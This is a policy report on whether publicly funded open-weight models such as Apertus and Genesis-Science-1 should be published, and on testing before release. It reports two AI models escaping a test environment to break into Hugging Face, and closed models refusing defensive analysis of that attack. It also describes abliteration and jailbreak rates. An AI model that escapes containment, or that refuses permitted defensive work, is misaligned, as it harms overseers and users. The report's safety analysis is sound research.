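# Release responsibility for open-weight models built with public money

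## What open-weight models are and how governments pay for them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Companies build most of the well-known ones. Governments now support some as well, through grants, time on national supercomputers, or data and staff from state laboratories. Publication is hard to reverse because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep it, whatever the developer or the government later decides. What the developer publishes and what the public funder contributed determine how much testing the funder should ask for before release and what it can still do afterwards.

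### What the developer publishes

A language model is a calculation that takes in text and predicts the next fragment, called a token. The prediction depends on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. In training, the developer feeds text through the model, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The finished weights are stored as an ordinary computer file. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives a file size of 132 gigabytes for the larger version of Apertus, a Swiss public model with 70 billion parameters. A firm that tried the weights before release compressed them enough to run on a single graphics processor.

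Anyone who has the file can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs far less computing than the original training and can add an ability or remove a behaviour. The result is called a derivative model. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL used Apertus as one of the bases for MeditronFO, a framework for building medical models, according to the Swiss national supercomputing centre (CSCS, 2026). In a simpler change, someone outside the project removed the image and audio parts of the smaller Apertus and republished the text-only version as *Apertus 1.5 8B* under the original licence.

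A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some are trained into the weights, such as refusals of requests for weapon recipes. Others run outside the model, such as a filter that reads each answer and blocks the dangerous ones. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the filter. Trained refusals take a little more work to remove, but the Apertus figures show how superficial they can be. Xu and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version refused 3.6 per cent of requests on a benchmark of borderline requests after its first round of fine-tuning and 81.5 per cent after its last. Over the same stages, its score on questions about hazardous knowledge went from 51.7 to 53.4 per cent. The later training made the model refuse more often without removing its hazardous knowledge. The team accepts that further fine-tuning can remove the refusals. With Apertus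 this isn't necessary, because the project also publishes the checkpoint from each training stage, so anyone can download the more compliant early version.

With hosted access, the weights stay on a server that an operator controls, and users send in questions and get answers back. The operator can log requests, run a filter, block abusive users or quickly swap in a corrected model. Many models are available both ways. CSCS runs Apertus 1.5 as a service for Swiss academics, but the same weights are also on a public download site, so the controls on the CSCS server apply only to people who choose to use it.

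Publishing a model's weights is also different from publishing everything behind them. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Apertus* that most so-called open models are open-weight only. Their developers keep the training data to themselves and often reveal little beyond its size. A "fully open" model comes with its data, code and training recipes as well as its weights. Xu and colleagues add a fifth item, the written values that guide the model's behaviour. On the OSAI Index's *Apertus* page, the graders ask separate questions about the scientific paper, data documentation, licences and programming interface. The extra material lets outsiders audit or rebuild a model, but the weights are enough for someone who only wants to use or misuse it.

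Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A model that can produce a dangerous recipe adds little harm if a web search turns up the same recipe, but a great deal if the recipe isn't available anywhere else.

### Funder, developer, host and user

The funder provides money or in-kind support. The developer trains the model and publishes the weights. A host distributes copies or runs the model for others, and the user applies it to a task. In public programmes, one body often fills several of these roles. CSCS funded Apertus with computing time, helped to develop it and now hosts it. Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecommunications company, contributed to the funding and sells access to the model. Public AI hosts Apertus but did not build it, and its *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes the organisation as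 the model's official international deployer. The Canton of Ticino is a user that translates sensitive government documents with Apertus on its own systems. A user who fine-tunes the weights and republishes them becomes the developer of a new model.

An institution that both funds and develops a model can release it without persuading anyone outside it that the tests were good enough. If a separate developer builds the model, the funder has only the powers it wrote into the agreement.

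### The forms public money takes

Every funder has the most influence before it commits anything, when it can ask for a test plan, choose the licence and name the person who must sign off on the release. How much influence it keeps after the award depends a good deal on the kind of support.

Grants are the most familiar kind. In October 2026 the US Department of Energy added 18 awards to its Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI, bringing the first-year total to 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Some of those awards were for a first phase and some for a second. Phased grants let a funder look at results before deciding whether to pay for the next stage. A funder that pays everything at the start can only enforce the grant's conditions. After release it may still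 demand reports or refuse the next application, but neither step affects the copies already in circulation.

Supercomputer time gives the funder more physical control, because the funder runs the machine. While the Apertus 1.5 team was collecting images from the web, its downloader contacted blacklisted addresses and set off CSCS's security monitoring, and the collection stopped until the two sides had built a better filter. Later, another project needed the entire machine for about two weeks, and Apertus training had to fit into nights and weekends. The operator can also see how large a training run is and can halt it. This control ends when the developer copies the finished weights elsewhere, and returns only if the developer needs the machine for the next version. India and South Korea have also used computing time to back private firms that build national models.

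A state laboratory or public university that develops the model itself has the most control before release, because its staff hold the only copy and it can delay for as long as it likes. But the people who judge whether the model is ready have often spent years building it and have promised it to the public, which gives them an incentive to release it. After release, the institution can publish corrected versions and take down its own page, but it has no more control over other people's copies than a private company would.

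Governments can also fund a model with data and staff time, which are easy to overlook as funding. A ministry may share scientific records and lend experts to write test questions without transferring any money. It decides which records to share, and on what terms, before the agreement is made. It can still withhold its experts' approval or the use of its name before release. But unless the contract says otherwise, it cannot stop a developer that owns the computing resources and the weights from releasing the model anyway. After release, the ministry can withdraw little except future cooperation.

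With a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a model or a service built on it. Because the government pays after delivery, it can make safety tests a condition of acceptance and make later orders depend on prompt repairs. This leverage lasts longer than the leverage from other forms of funding, but it ends when the developer no longer needs the government's business.

### Apertus

Apertus (Latin for "open") comes closest to being a model built entirely by the public sector. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with CSCS and published the first version in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the project received more than 10 million hours of graphics-processor time on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, and funding from the ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities. Those hours also covered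 research into other, more specialised models. Swisscom and other partners also contributed.

The team trained the first version on about 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. Roughly 40 per cent of the text was not in English, an unusually high share. The team left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even where older archives still held copies. In a safety advisory, Hernández-Cano and colleagues warned that the models might still produce toxic text and other unsafe behaviour. They said nobody should deploy the models without additional testing for the intended use, which leaves part of the testing to whoever downloads them.

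Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. The team trained the existing models further, to a total of 19 trillion tokens for the smaller and 17 trillion for the larger, and added the ability to accept images and sound as input. CSCS again supported the work with a grant. Over the whole project it allocated about 9 million processor-hours, of which the main training runs used roughly 2 million. Public funding in this case is an ongoing commitment, and the funder has another chance to set terms with each new version.

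The Apertus weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. Downloaders must also accept a use policy and share an email address and username, according to the model's description page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. This creates a record that they agreed to the policy and lets the project contact them about updates, but it doesn't verify their identity or intentions. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reported more than four million downloads by September 2026 and continuing weaknesses on key tasks.

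The tests before release were more demanding than the gate. Xu and colleagues assumed that refusals do not protect an open-weight model, so they examined what the model could do once someone had removed them. For every release candidate, they made an "abliterated" copy by editing out the internal signal that produces refusals, and tested both versions. Testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Their report and a recommendation from the project's safety and security lead informed the decision whether to release the model, and a single risk could block release if it was likely and severe enough.

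Three outside organizations also had early access to the model. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, examined its use for hacking. The Cyber-Defence Campus of the federal defence department examined overall risk. Spiez Laboratory, part of the federal civil protection office, examined risks involving chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Swiss state therefore helped pay for the model and supplied two of its three independent safety testers.

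On weapons, the project's threat model was a moderately skilled attacker working at home. The abliterated copies wrote realistic-looking recipes, but in the cases examined none held enough information for assembly at home, and none went beyond what the web already offers. This comparison with the web is in practice a marginal-risk test, but it has a large gap. Xu and colleagues say they did not test the making of biological and nuclear weapons because both need equipment or materials that a home attacker could not get, and because they saw such tests as a matter for frontier models. On hacking, the security company found limited usefulness, well below that of other common open-weight models. In several tests the Serbian answers were worse, with fewer refusals or fewer corrections of harmful advice.

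Results on the standard benchmarks are less reassuring. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, some asked plainly and some using "jailbreaks", wordings that people devised to get round refusals. The smaller Apertus complied with 1.3 per cent of the plain requests and 31.5 per cent of the jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main defence against misuse is the model's limited ability, and that its training to refuse protects much less. This reasoning holds for a mid-sized model in 2026 but would fail for the stronger successors that the project plans.

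The process limits what outsiders can check. The team keeps its manual test criteria private because they could help an attacker, and it shares the full review only on request. The technical report with the results came out in October, more than two months after the weights, so outsiders could not weigh the published evidence before the release became irreversible.

### Genesis-Science-1

The American programme is more ambitious and harder to classify. On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy and Arcee AI, a US company that builds open-weight models, announced Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific computing work such as modernising old research code and running simulation campaigns. Arcee AI promised in *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) that the model would be in the trillion-parameter class and that its weights would come out "later this year". In August the department was still inviting outsiders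 to contribute training data.

The company and the department split the work unevenly. Under the terms in Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company secures the computing, curates the training data, trains the model and conducts "evaluation and release". Scientists at the national laboratories supply research data and software, define typical tasks, design evaluations and judge whether the results are sound. Arcee is a private business. In September, Dina's *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at more than $1 billion and that it had built its previous large model for about $20 million.

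Whether this counts as a publicly built model depends on which contribution one considers. The Department of Energy funds it by giving data and staff time, which for a scientific model may be what nobody else could supply. Its August announcement called the Genesis models "a shared public asset" (Department of Energy, 2026). But the announcements mention no public payment to Arcee and no time on the department's own supercomputers, and the model builds on the company's next generation of commercial models. It could fairly be described as a private model built with public data and staff time. Under the announced division of labour, Arcee therefore holds the weights when someone has to decide whether to publish them.

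The programme's public pages describe many controls on what goes into the model, which are different from controls on its release. Contributions of data and test material pass through five gates, which the Department of Energy (2026) names as scientific fit, rights and handling, expert and evaluation readiness, technical integration, and final selection. The department's own research materials must also clear a review before Arcee can train on them. That review could matter for safety because it can keep sensitive records out of the training data, but it does not measure what the finished model can do.

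Human review has a similarly narrow scope. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* promises that people will approve decisions on safety, security, publication and use of resources. In context, this describes the software in which the model will run, where a scientist approves before the system publishes a finding or uses more computing time. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without that software. The department acknowledges that open weights do not remove the need for permissions, evaluations and audit logs, and writes that the institution responsible for the work must enforce them. This rule is sensible for a national laboratory, but an anonymous downloader has no such institution to enforce these controls.

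The evaluations promised so far test whether the model does good science, including whether it can carry a workflow through to a report, recover from failed tools, and leave a record that another researcher can inspect. None of these pages specifies a licence, a test for dangerous capabilities, or a result that would stop the release. The agreement between the two parties may include such terms. Either way, the timetable leaves little time for long testing. Arcee promised to publish by the end of the year, and the first outside contributions of expert examples and test environments were due on 14 September, about fifteen weeks earlier.

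### Other publicly backed models

Apertus and Genesis-Science-1 mark two ends of a range, and two other model families fall between them. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that also receives public research money. EuroVLM, which handles images and text, comes from a European research consortium. Xu and colleagues ran safety benchmarks on both to compare them with their own models. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better.

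| Model | Public payer | Release terms | Published safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 (8 billion) | CSCS, in computing time | Apache 2.0 and a use policy; fully open | HarmBench 26.5%; image-based attacks 38.0%; manual tests with three outside testers |
| Genesis-Science-1 | US Department of Energy, in data and staff | Open weights promised; no licence announced | None in the programme's announcements |
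| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | US National Science Foundation, in part | Apache 2.0; fully open | HarmBench 21.0%, measured by Xu and colleagues |
| EuroVLM (9 billion) | European Union research funds | Fully open | Image-based attacks 52.1%, measured by Xu and colleagues |

The 26.5 per cent for Apertus combines the plain requests and the jailbreaks. On HarmBench, the same team measured 1.6 per cent for Qwen3.5, a Chinese company's open-weight model of similar size, and 39.2 per cent for Meta's much larger Llama 3.3, so a publicly backed model is not necessarily safer or less safe than a company's. All of these percentages are for models with their refusals intact. Only the manual Apertus tests covered what remains after a downloader removes the refusals.

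## The case for publishing publicly funded weights as a public good

Many people who build AI models with public money think the weights should be free for everyone. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues released the first version of Apertus, its technical lead, Imanol Schlag, described it as "built for the public good". *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, recommends under the slogan "public money, public AI" that governments require the AI research they fund to use permissive licences and to release its data, code, models and documentation. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) lists "permanent public goods" among the essential features of public AI.

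One argument for publishing the weights is that training a large model takes millions of processor-hours, while copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Once the public has paid for the training, each extra user benefits without taking anything from anyone else, so a funder that withholds the weights wastes much of what it bought.

### How far weights fit the definition

Economists use "public good" in a narrower sense than Schlag did. Their definition goes back to Paul Samuelson's work of 1954, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and excluding anyone is impractical. Street lighting is a standard example. A streaming service is instead what economists call a club good, since any number of people can watch the same film but the company can lock out those who don't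 pay.

Copying a file doesn't wear it out, so weights easily meet the condition that one person's use leaves no less for others. Whether the developer can exclude people depends on how it releases the model. With hosted access, the operator can close a user's account, as a streaming service can. A developer that publishes the weights under a permissive licence permanently gives up that power.

The definition also helps explain why public money might be necessary. A company can't charge much for a file that anyone may copy, so it tends to publish weights only while that helps some other part of its business. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that Meta would end its open Llama series and shift towards closed models.

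Running a model takes processors and electricity, so Tan and colleagues call the most capable models "impure public goods". They compare these models to a free library so large that readers can't find a book without hiring a guide. The cost of running a model varies. A university department could afford the one graphics processor that a compressed Apertus needs, but a trillion-parameter model such as Genesis-Science-1 would need several.

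Supporters of public AI acknowledge that some of these models get little use. In January 2026, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had about 6 million monthly downloads, compared with 170,000 for the non-profit OLMo 3, according to Tan and colleagues. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* describes "a fragmented landscape of publicly-funded models that are not actually being used". The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body, keeps a register of open software, data and content that meet its nine requirements. The register listed 241 entries at the start of 2026, but Stinckwich and colleagues reported in July that no AI system had formal recognition.

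A model with published weights meets most of the technical definition of a public good, but publishing them doesn't guarantee that the public benefits. Tan and colleagues conclude that governments should pay for servers and upkeep as well as training.

### What taxpayers and scientists gain

The simplest argument is that it is unfair for taxpayers to fund a model's training and then have to pay a company for access. This supports a right to use the model, but not necessarily a right to a copy, since a free public service would also let taxpayers use it. A copy on the user's own machine, however, keeps working if the service changes its terms or loses its budget, and it sends no documents elsewhere. When Xu and colleagues released Apertus 1.5, the Basel news site Bajour was already running the model locally to prepare its daily newsletter and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

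Permanence matters most in science, where other researchers need to run the same model to check a result. Companies update hosted models when they choose, sometimes without announcing it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of whether a model can recognise prime numbers. Performance varied by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody outside the company can repeat that half of the experiment.

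*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42 per cent of the mentions, the company had retired the model by publication or was due to do so within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it. The count leaves out unannounced changes to models that stay available, so it may understate the risk to reproducibility. It also treats open-weight models as never retiring, which is true only while somebody keeps a copy. Wolfrath and colleagues therefore want researchers to archive the weights alongside the paper.

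How much scientists need the weights depends on what they are trying to find out. Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model good enough to show that something is possible, or to suggest solutions that a researcher can verify independently. Comparing closed models fairly is harder, because a commercial service adds hidden instructions, filters and tools, and an outsider can't tell which part produced the answer. Studying the mechanisms inside a model requires at least the weights, and sometimes the training data or code too. A fully open release such as Apertus therefore serves science better than weights alone.

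Scientists seem to want open models. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) analysed 157,446 papers whose authors used language models. Of the 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, 44 per cent used an open-weight one. Dunivin warns against reading this as a commitment to open science, because cost, performance, language and availability also shape the choice.

### Independence from a few suppliers

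On 12 June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The restrictions ended on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The episode gave advocates of national models a concrete example, because no government could have cut off access to weights already on a hospital's own server.

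Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 46 countries that have put public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, which are meant to give a country control over the AI it relies on. The computing grants behind Apertus had a stated goal of protecting "Switzerland's digital sovereignty", according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now*.

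Open weights remove dependence on the model's supplier, but other kinds of dependence remain. The Swiss team trained Apertus on a machine with more than 10,000 Nvidia processors, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. Kerry supports national ambitions in AI but argues that no country can develop the technology entirely alone. Apertus is also less capable than private companies' frontier models, and Schlag has said it isn't meant to compete with them. A hospital that lost Fable 5 could therefore use Apertus for some tasks but probably not for the hardest. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe might do better with small, efficient models than with an expensive race to close a gap of a few percentage points.

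A more basic objection is that sovereignty requires a government to possess the weights, not to publish them. Switzerland could run Apertus for its own hospitals and keep the weights private. The best reply is that most countries and almost all small firms can't train a large model themselves. They become independent only if someone else publishes one, and a licence to download it is more useful to them than a foreign state's promise of access.

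### Competition and the industry letter

If anyone may download a model, any number of hosts can offer it, and a host that charges far more than its costs will lose customers to cheaper ones. The owner of a closed model sets its price. Open weights also let a firm build a specialised product without paying for the original training.

Companies made this case in an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers argue that open weights widen access, lower costs and free customers from relying on a single provider. They ask policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They give no figures for the savings, so the letter is better evidence of what the industry wants than of how far prices would fall.

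The list of signers grew quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 at launch, without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32, by then including OpenAI. The August version carries about 270 names, including Google and Amazon but still not Anthropic.

Many of the signers would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells processors to people who run open models, Microsoft rents out servers, and Hugging Face distributes the files. Arcee AI, the developer of Genesis-Science-1, also signed. Some signers are also connected to each other. *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, points out that a lobby group signed alongside the two investment firms that had led its founding. Companies that sell closed models have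 the opposite interest, and Constantin notes that the three absent at launch stood to gain most from a crackdown. These interests are a reason to give the number of signatures less weight, though they don't make either side wrong.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that if governments pay to run open models, Meta and other companies benefit, because lower running costs leave more profit for whoever sells the applications.

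### The risk of leaving the field to foreign models

The letter's signers warn that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, took this to mean that users would move to Chinese systems, although the letter never mentions China. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), published on 10 August, argues openly that people will adopt the best models whatever their origin, so rules that penalise American open-weight models would hand leadership to other countries. It compares such rules to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home and sped up Chinese dominance abroad.

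Dunivin's figures support part of this. Chinese models accounted for 60.5 per cent of open-weight use in the single-family papers of 2026, while Llama's share of those papers fell from 12.0 per cent in 2025 to 8.6 per cent. But much of the Chinese lead comes from researchers in China. Among papers with no visible link to China, Dunivin estimates that 9.2 per cent used a Chinese open-weight model and 18.5 per cent another open-weight model. Most of the rest used closed models. A European scientist without a domestic open model might well use a closed American service instead of a Chinese open model, and still depend on a foreign supplier. A public model would have to be good to change this. Mistral, the main European family, appeared in only 0.8 per cent of the single-family papers.

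US officials weighed the same trade-off in July 2024 in *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). They wrote that rival states could take American weights, save the cost of training and put the models to military use, but that widely available American models could draw partner countries away from rivals' technology. The officials assumed that many American open models were better than most closed models elsewhere. Since then, Chinese developers have caught up enough to lead open-weight use in science, so withholding an American model now denies rivals less than it would have in 2024.

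NTIA concluded that the evidence on marginal risks and benefits was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government monitor the evidence and act if risks crossed a threshold. Advocates of open weights can fairly cite this against a general ban, but it is weaker support for automatically publishing publicly funded models. A funder that sets conditions on a grant is deciding what to buy, so it can reasonably be cautious on thinner evidence than would justify limiting what private developers may do with their own work.

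### Objections and replies

Released weights are a public good partly because the developer can't exclude anyone from using them, so they are available to criminals and hostile states as well as to poor hospitals. The July letter concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders need capable models too, and that outsiders who can examine a model will find and fix its faults, as they do with open-source software.

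The Brookings commentary gives a good example of how open weights can help defenders. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, Anthropic's closed models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated the analysis of an attack like an attack. The staff then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. However, that model would presumably have helped an attacker just as readily, and the defenders managed with a model that was already public. The case shows the value of having some capable open models, but a funder deciding whether to release a new and stronger one would still have to ask how much it would add for attackers and for defenders.

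The comparison with open-source software is weaker. Programmers can read source code line by line, but Huxiu objects that nobody can read a model's billions of numbers that way, so openness mainly lets people test the model. Tan and colleagues favour open models but write that these are often less safe than closed ones because volunteers and underfunded groups can't sustain the safety work.

Supporters can also reply that public models add little risk because they lag behind models that companies have already published. That is plausible for Apertus. But the arguments from sovereignty and competition depend on public models being good enough to replace the leading ones, and this reply becomes weaker as public models improve.

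Another objection is free-riding, since one treasury pays while the whole world benefits. A foreign company can build a product on Apertus without giving the Swiss anything in return. But copying takes nothing from Swiss users, and the model may be worth its cost for its benefits to Switzerland alone. Apertus covers Swiss German and Romansh, which other developers have largely neglected, and Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, told EPFL that openness helps to attract talent. Sweden likewise paid for a model, GPT-SW3, because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish. However, each country has only a small computing budget when it works alone. Tan and colleagues write that Europe's separate language projects split public resources so finely that none could build a frontier model.

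A funder could also publish the data and code but hold back the newest weights. Outsiders could then examine what went into the model and reuse the methods, but most could not rebuild it because few laboratories have enough computing power to repeat the training. Research on a model's inner workings also needs the weights themselves. A delay would harm science less than a permanent refusal. Researchers checking a paper need the exact version it used, even if that version is two years old, so a funder could archive every version and publish each one later. In the meantime, a public host could offer fixed versions, which Michaelov and colleagues say no commercial provider guarantees. Small firms and foreign governments would lose more from the delay because they want current models.

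### Duties that supporters accept

Most people who make this case want developers to do more than publish the weights. Before the model's first release, the Swiss team promised to document its design, training methods and proper use. A working group of the Digital Public Goods Alliance and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, goes further. Stinckwich and colleagues report that it recommends developers supply test results for bias and security, a risk assessment, a guide to responsible use and a plan for building in safety. The group rejected licences that forbid harmful uses because it considered them too hard to enforce. Stinckwich and colleagues add that funders should tie renewals to regular reports on outcomes, and that every project should state who is responsible for what and how people who are harmed can seek redress.

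Tan and colleagues propose that governments make auditor access a condition of public funding, keep fixed versions for auditors to examine, and separate the body that provides the computing from the one being evaluated. Apertus would not meet the last requirement, because CSCS filled both roles.

Most of these duties concern disclosure, and the working group would rely largely on what developers report about themselves. Stinckwich and colleagues criticise the lack of an independent check in its proposals. A model that falls short of the Alliance's standard does not receive the digital public good label, but its developer can still publish the weights.

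## The case for releasing weights only after they pass tests

A developer could meet all the disclosure duties that supporters of open weights accept and still publish a dangerous model, as long as it documented the danger. Supporters of mandatory testing before release want the results to decide whether the weights are published at all. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that openness should depend on demonstrated safety rather than on ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. Their main reason is that nobody can recall published weights, so the developer has to act before publication.

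Each developer currently decides for itself how much safety testing to do before releasing a model's weights. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to do more safety tests. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* The two Chinese companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders have to rely on that judgment.

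Governments could require tests by law. In 2024 NTIA recommended that the US government set criteria for which powerful models should be tested before their weights become widely available. By 2026 the government had a voluntary safety review for new models, but it apparently left out open-weight ones (MacCarthy 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). MacCarthy wants Congress to make the review mandatory for both open and closed models and ban any that fail.

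A public funder can make test results a condition of the grant without waiting for Congress, and a developer that wants the money has to agree. But the condition covers only models that the government pays for, and a pass covers only the version that the testers examined. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that no mechanism exists for evaluating derivative models before people use them. Still, the condition applies while the developer has the only copies, which is when it is most useful.

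### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose several levels of access instead of a choice between open and closed. Evaluators would test a model against specific threats, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. They would then compare the results with risk thresholds developed by government AI safety institutes and outside specialists. The comparison would determine how widely the developer could share the model:

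- Most models would remain free for anyone to download, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones that a credible standard rated as low-risk.
- If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only credentialed researchers could download it. UK Biobank already shares medical data in this way.
- Other researchers could use a sandbox, an environment in which they work with the model without receiving its weights.
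- If no level of access was safe enough, the developer would not release the model at all, even if that left most of the world without it.

A vetted download gives every approved researcher a complete copy of the model, and a single leak would turn a restricted release into a public one. In a sandbox, the operator can still close an account. A funder that is seriously worried about a model should therefore be wary of vetted downloads, however good the vetting is.

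The scheme has no numerical thresholds yet. Özcan and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's "safety case" approach as an example of how to assess a release. A safety case is a structured argument that links precise claims about a system's safety to evidence for them. Özcan and colleagues also acknowledge that the safety institutes have different priorities. The British institute concentrates on frontier models, for example, and Singapore's seems more interested in particular applications.

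*Beyond the Binary* groups funders with developers because funders supply the capital and infrastructure that make a model possible. It recommends that they pay for research on safeguards that survive tampering and on which parts of a release add the most risk. It also recommends that they support methods for evaluating releases, teams that attack models to find weaknesses, and sandboxes for researchers. It doesn't recommend making grants conditional on test results, so a funder that did this would be going further than the proposal.

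Tiers would work well in a grant agreement, which could set a level of access for each test result. With a simple pass or fail, a bad result means the public has paid for a model nobody may use, so everyone involved has a strong reason to avoid that result. With tiers, researchers can still use a model in a sandbox if it is too risky for open download, so testers can report a problem without writing off the whole investment.

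*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a similar approach. Access can begin with a small group using the company's servers, widen to the public under monitoring, and end with open weights if the evidence supports it. Users can also fine-tune a model on the company's servers without receiving the weights. Before publishing the weights of its Inkling models, the company ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It also fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models did.

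Thinking Machines made that decision itself. It also admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next or what should stop the process, though it plans to publish more detailed rules. For now, a funder copying this approach would have to write its own thresholds.

### Payment only for models that meet the criteria

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) would make passing the tests a condition of payment. He calls for an "advance market commitment", an agreement to buy models that don't exist yet.

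The US government would first publish objective criteria for performance and safety and commit a sum of money. American developers would then raise their own funds and build models at their own risk. The government would pay only those that delivered a model that met the criteria. It would not take shares in the companies, and Hedlin says this would preserve competition and limit conflicts of interest.

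Some developers of open-weight models struggle to raise capital because investors see less profit in a product whose weights are free. The government commitment is meant to help by giving them future revenue to show investors, but Hedlin thinks it would have to total tens of billions of dollars. He also wants federal agencies that need customised models on their own machines to prefer secure, high-performing American open-weight models over closed ones.

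Like other supporters of American open weights, Hedlin fears that a US ban would leave the world market to Chinese companies. He thinks the United States, with an estimated 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity, is better placed to find ways to remove dangerous capabilities and build safeguards that people can't easily strip out.

This plan appeals to a cautious funder because a developer can't earn the money with performance alone. But a developer that fails the safety criteria loses the payment and still has the weights. It has already spent heavily on training and needs income, so it may well publish the model to attract customers for related services. To prevent this, the government would have to make developers promise, when they enter the scheme, to submit a model before publication and to hold it back if it fails on safety.

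Payment on delivery also favours companies that can borrow. ETH Zurich and EPFL could hardly have built Apertus this way, because they needed the computing time before they had anything to deliver. A grant paid in stages is more realistic for public laboratories, with the last payment depending on the model passing the tests.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for tested releases

A government can also use legal protection as an incentive. The leading American AI companies are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbor, which would shield them from competition law when they cooperate against security threats. One of those threats is distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one.

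*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute paper, proposes protection for companies that agree to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version has passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule matters because American companies now release open models irregularly, so businesses can't plan around the next one and often build on Chinese models instead. With regular releases, hosts would also compete on price for more American models.

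Unlike a grant condition, this bargain needs an act of Congress. It could also weaken companies' incentive to pass the evaluation. A developer that is paid to publish wants its model to pass, but the leading companies don't open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. If failing an evaluation excused them from publishing while they kept their legal protection, some would have little reason to fix the problem. An independent evaluator would therefore have to watch for companies that exaggerate their models' dangers as well as those that hide them.

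### How few developers run suitable tests

All three proposals assume that developers won't do enough testing voluntarily, and the best evidence for this comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. It proposes a set of "proportional evaluation" approaches and compares developers' practices against them. Of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one fulfilled all four approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none of them.

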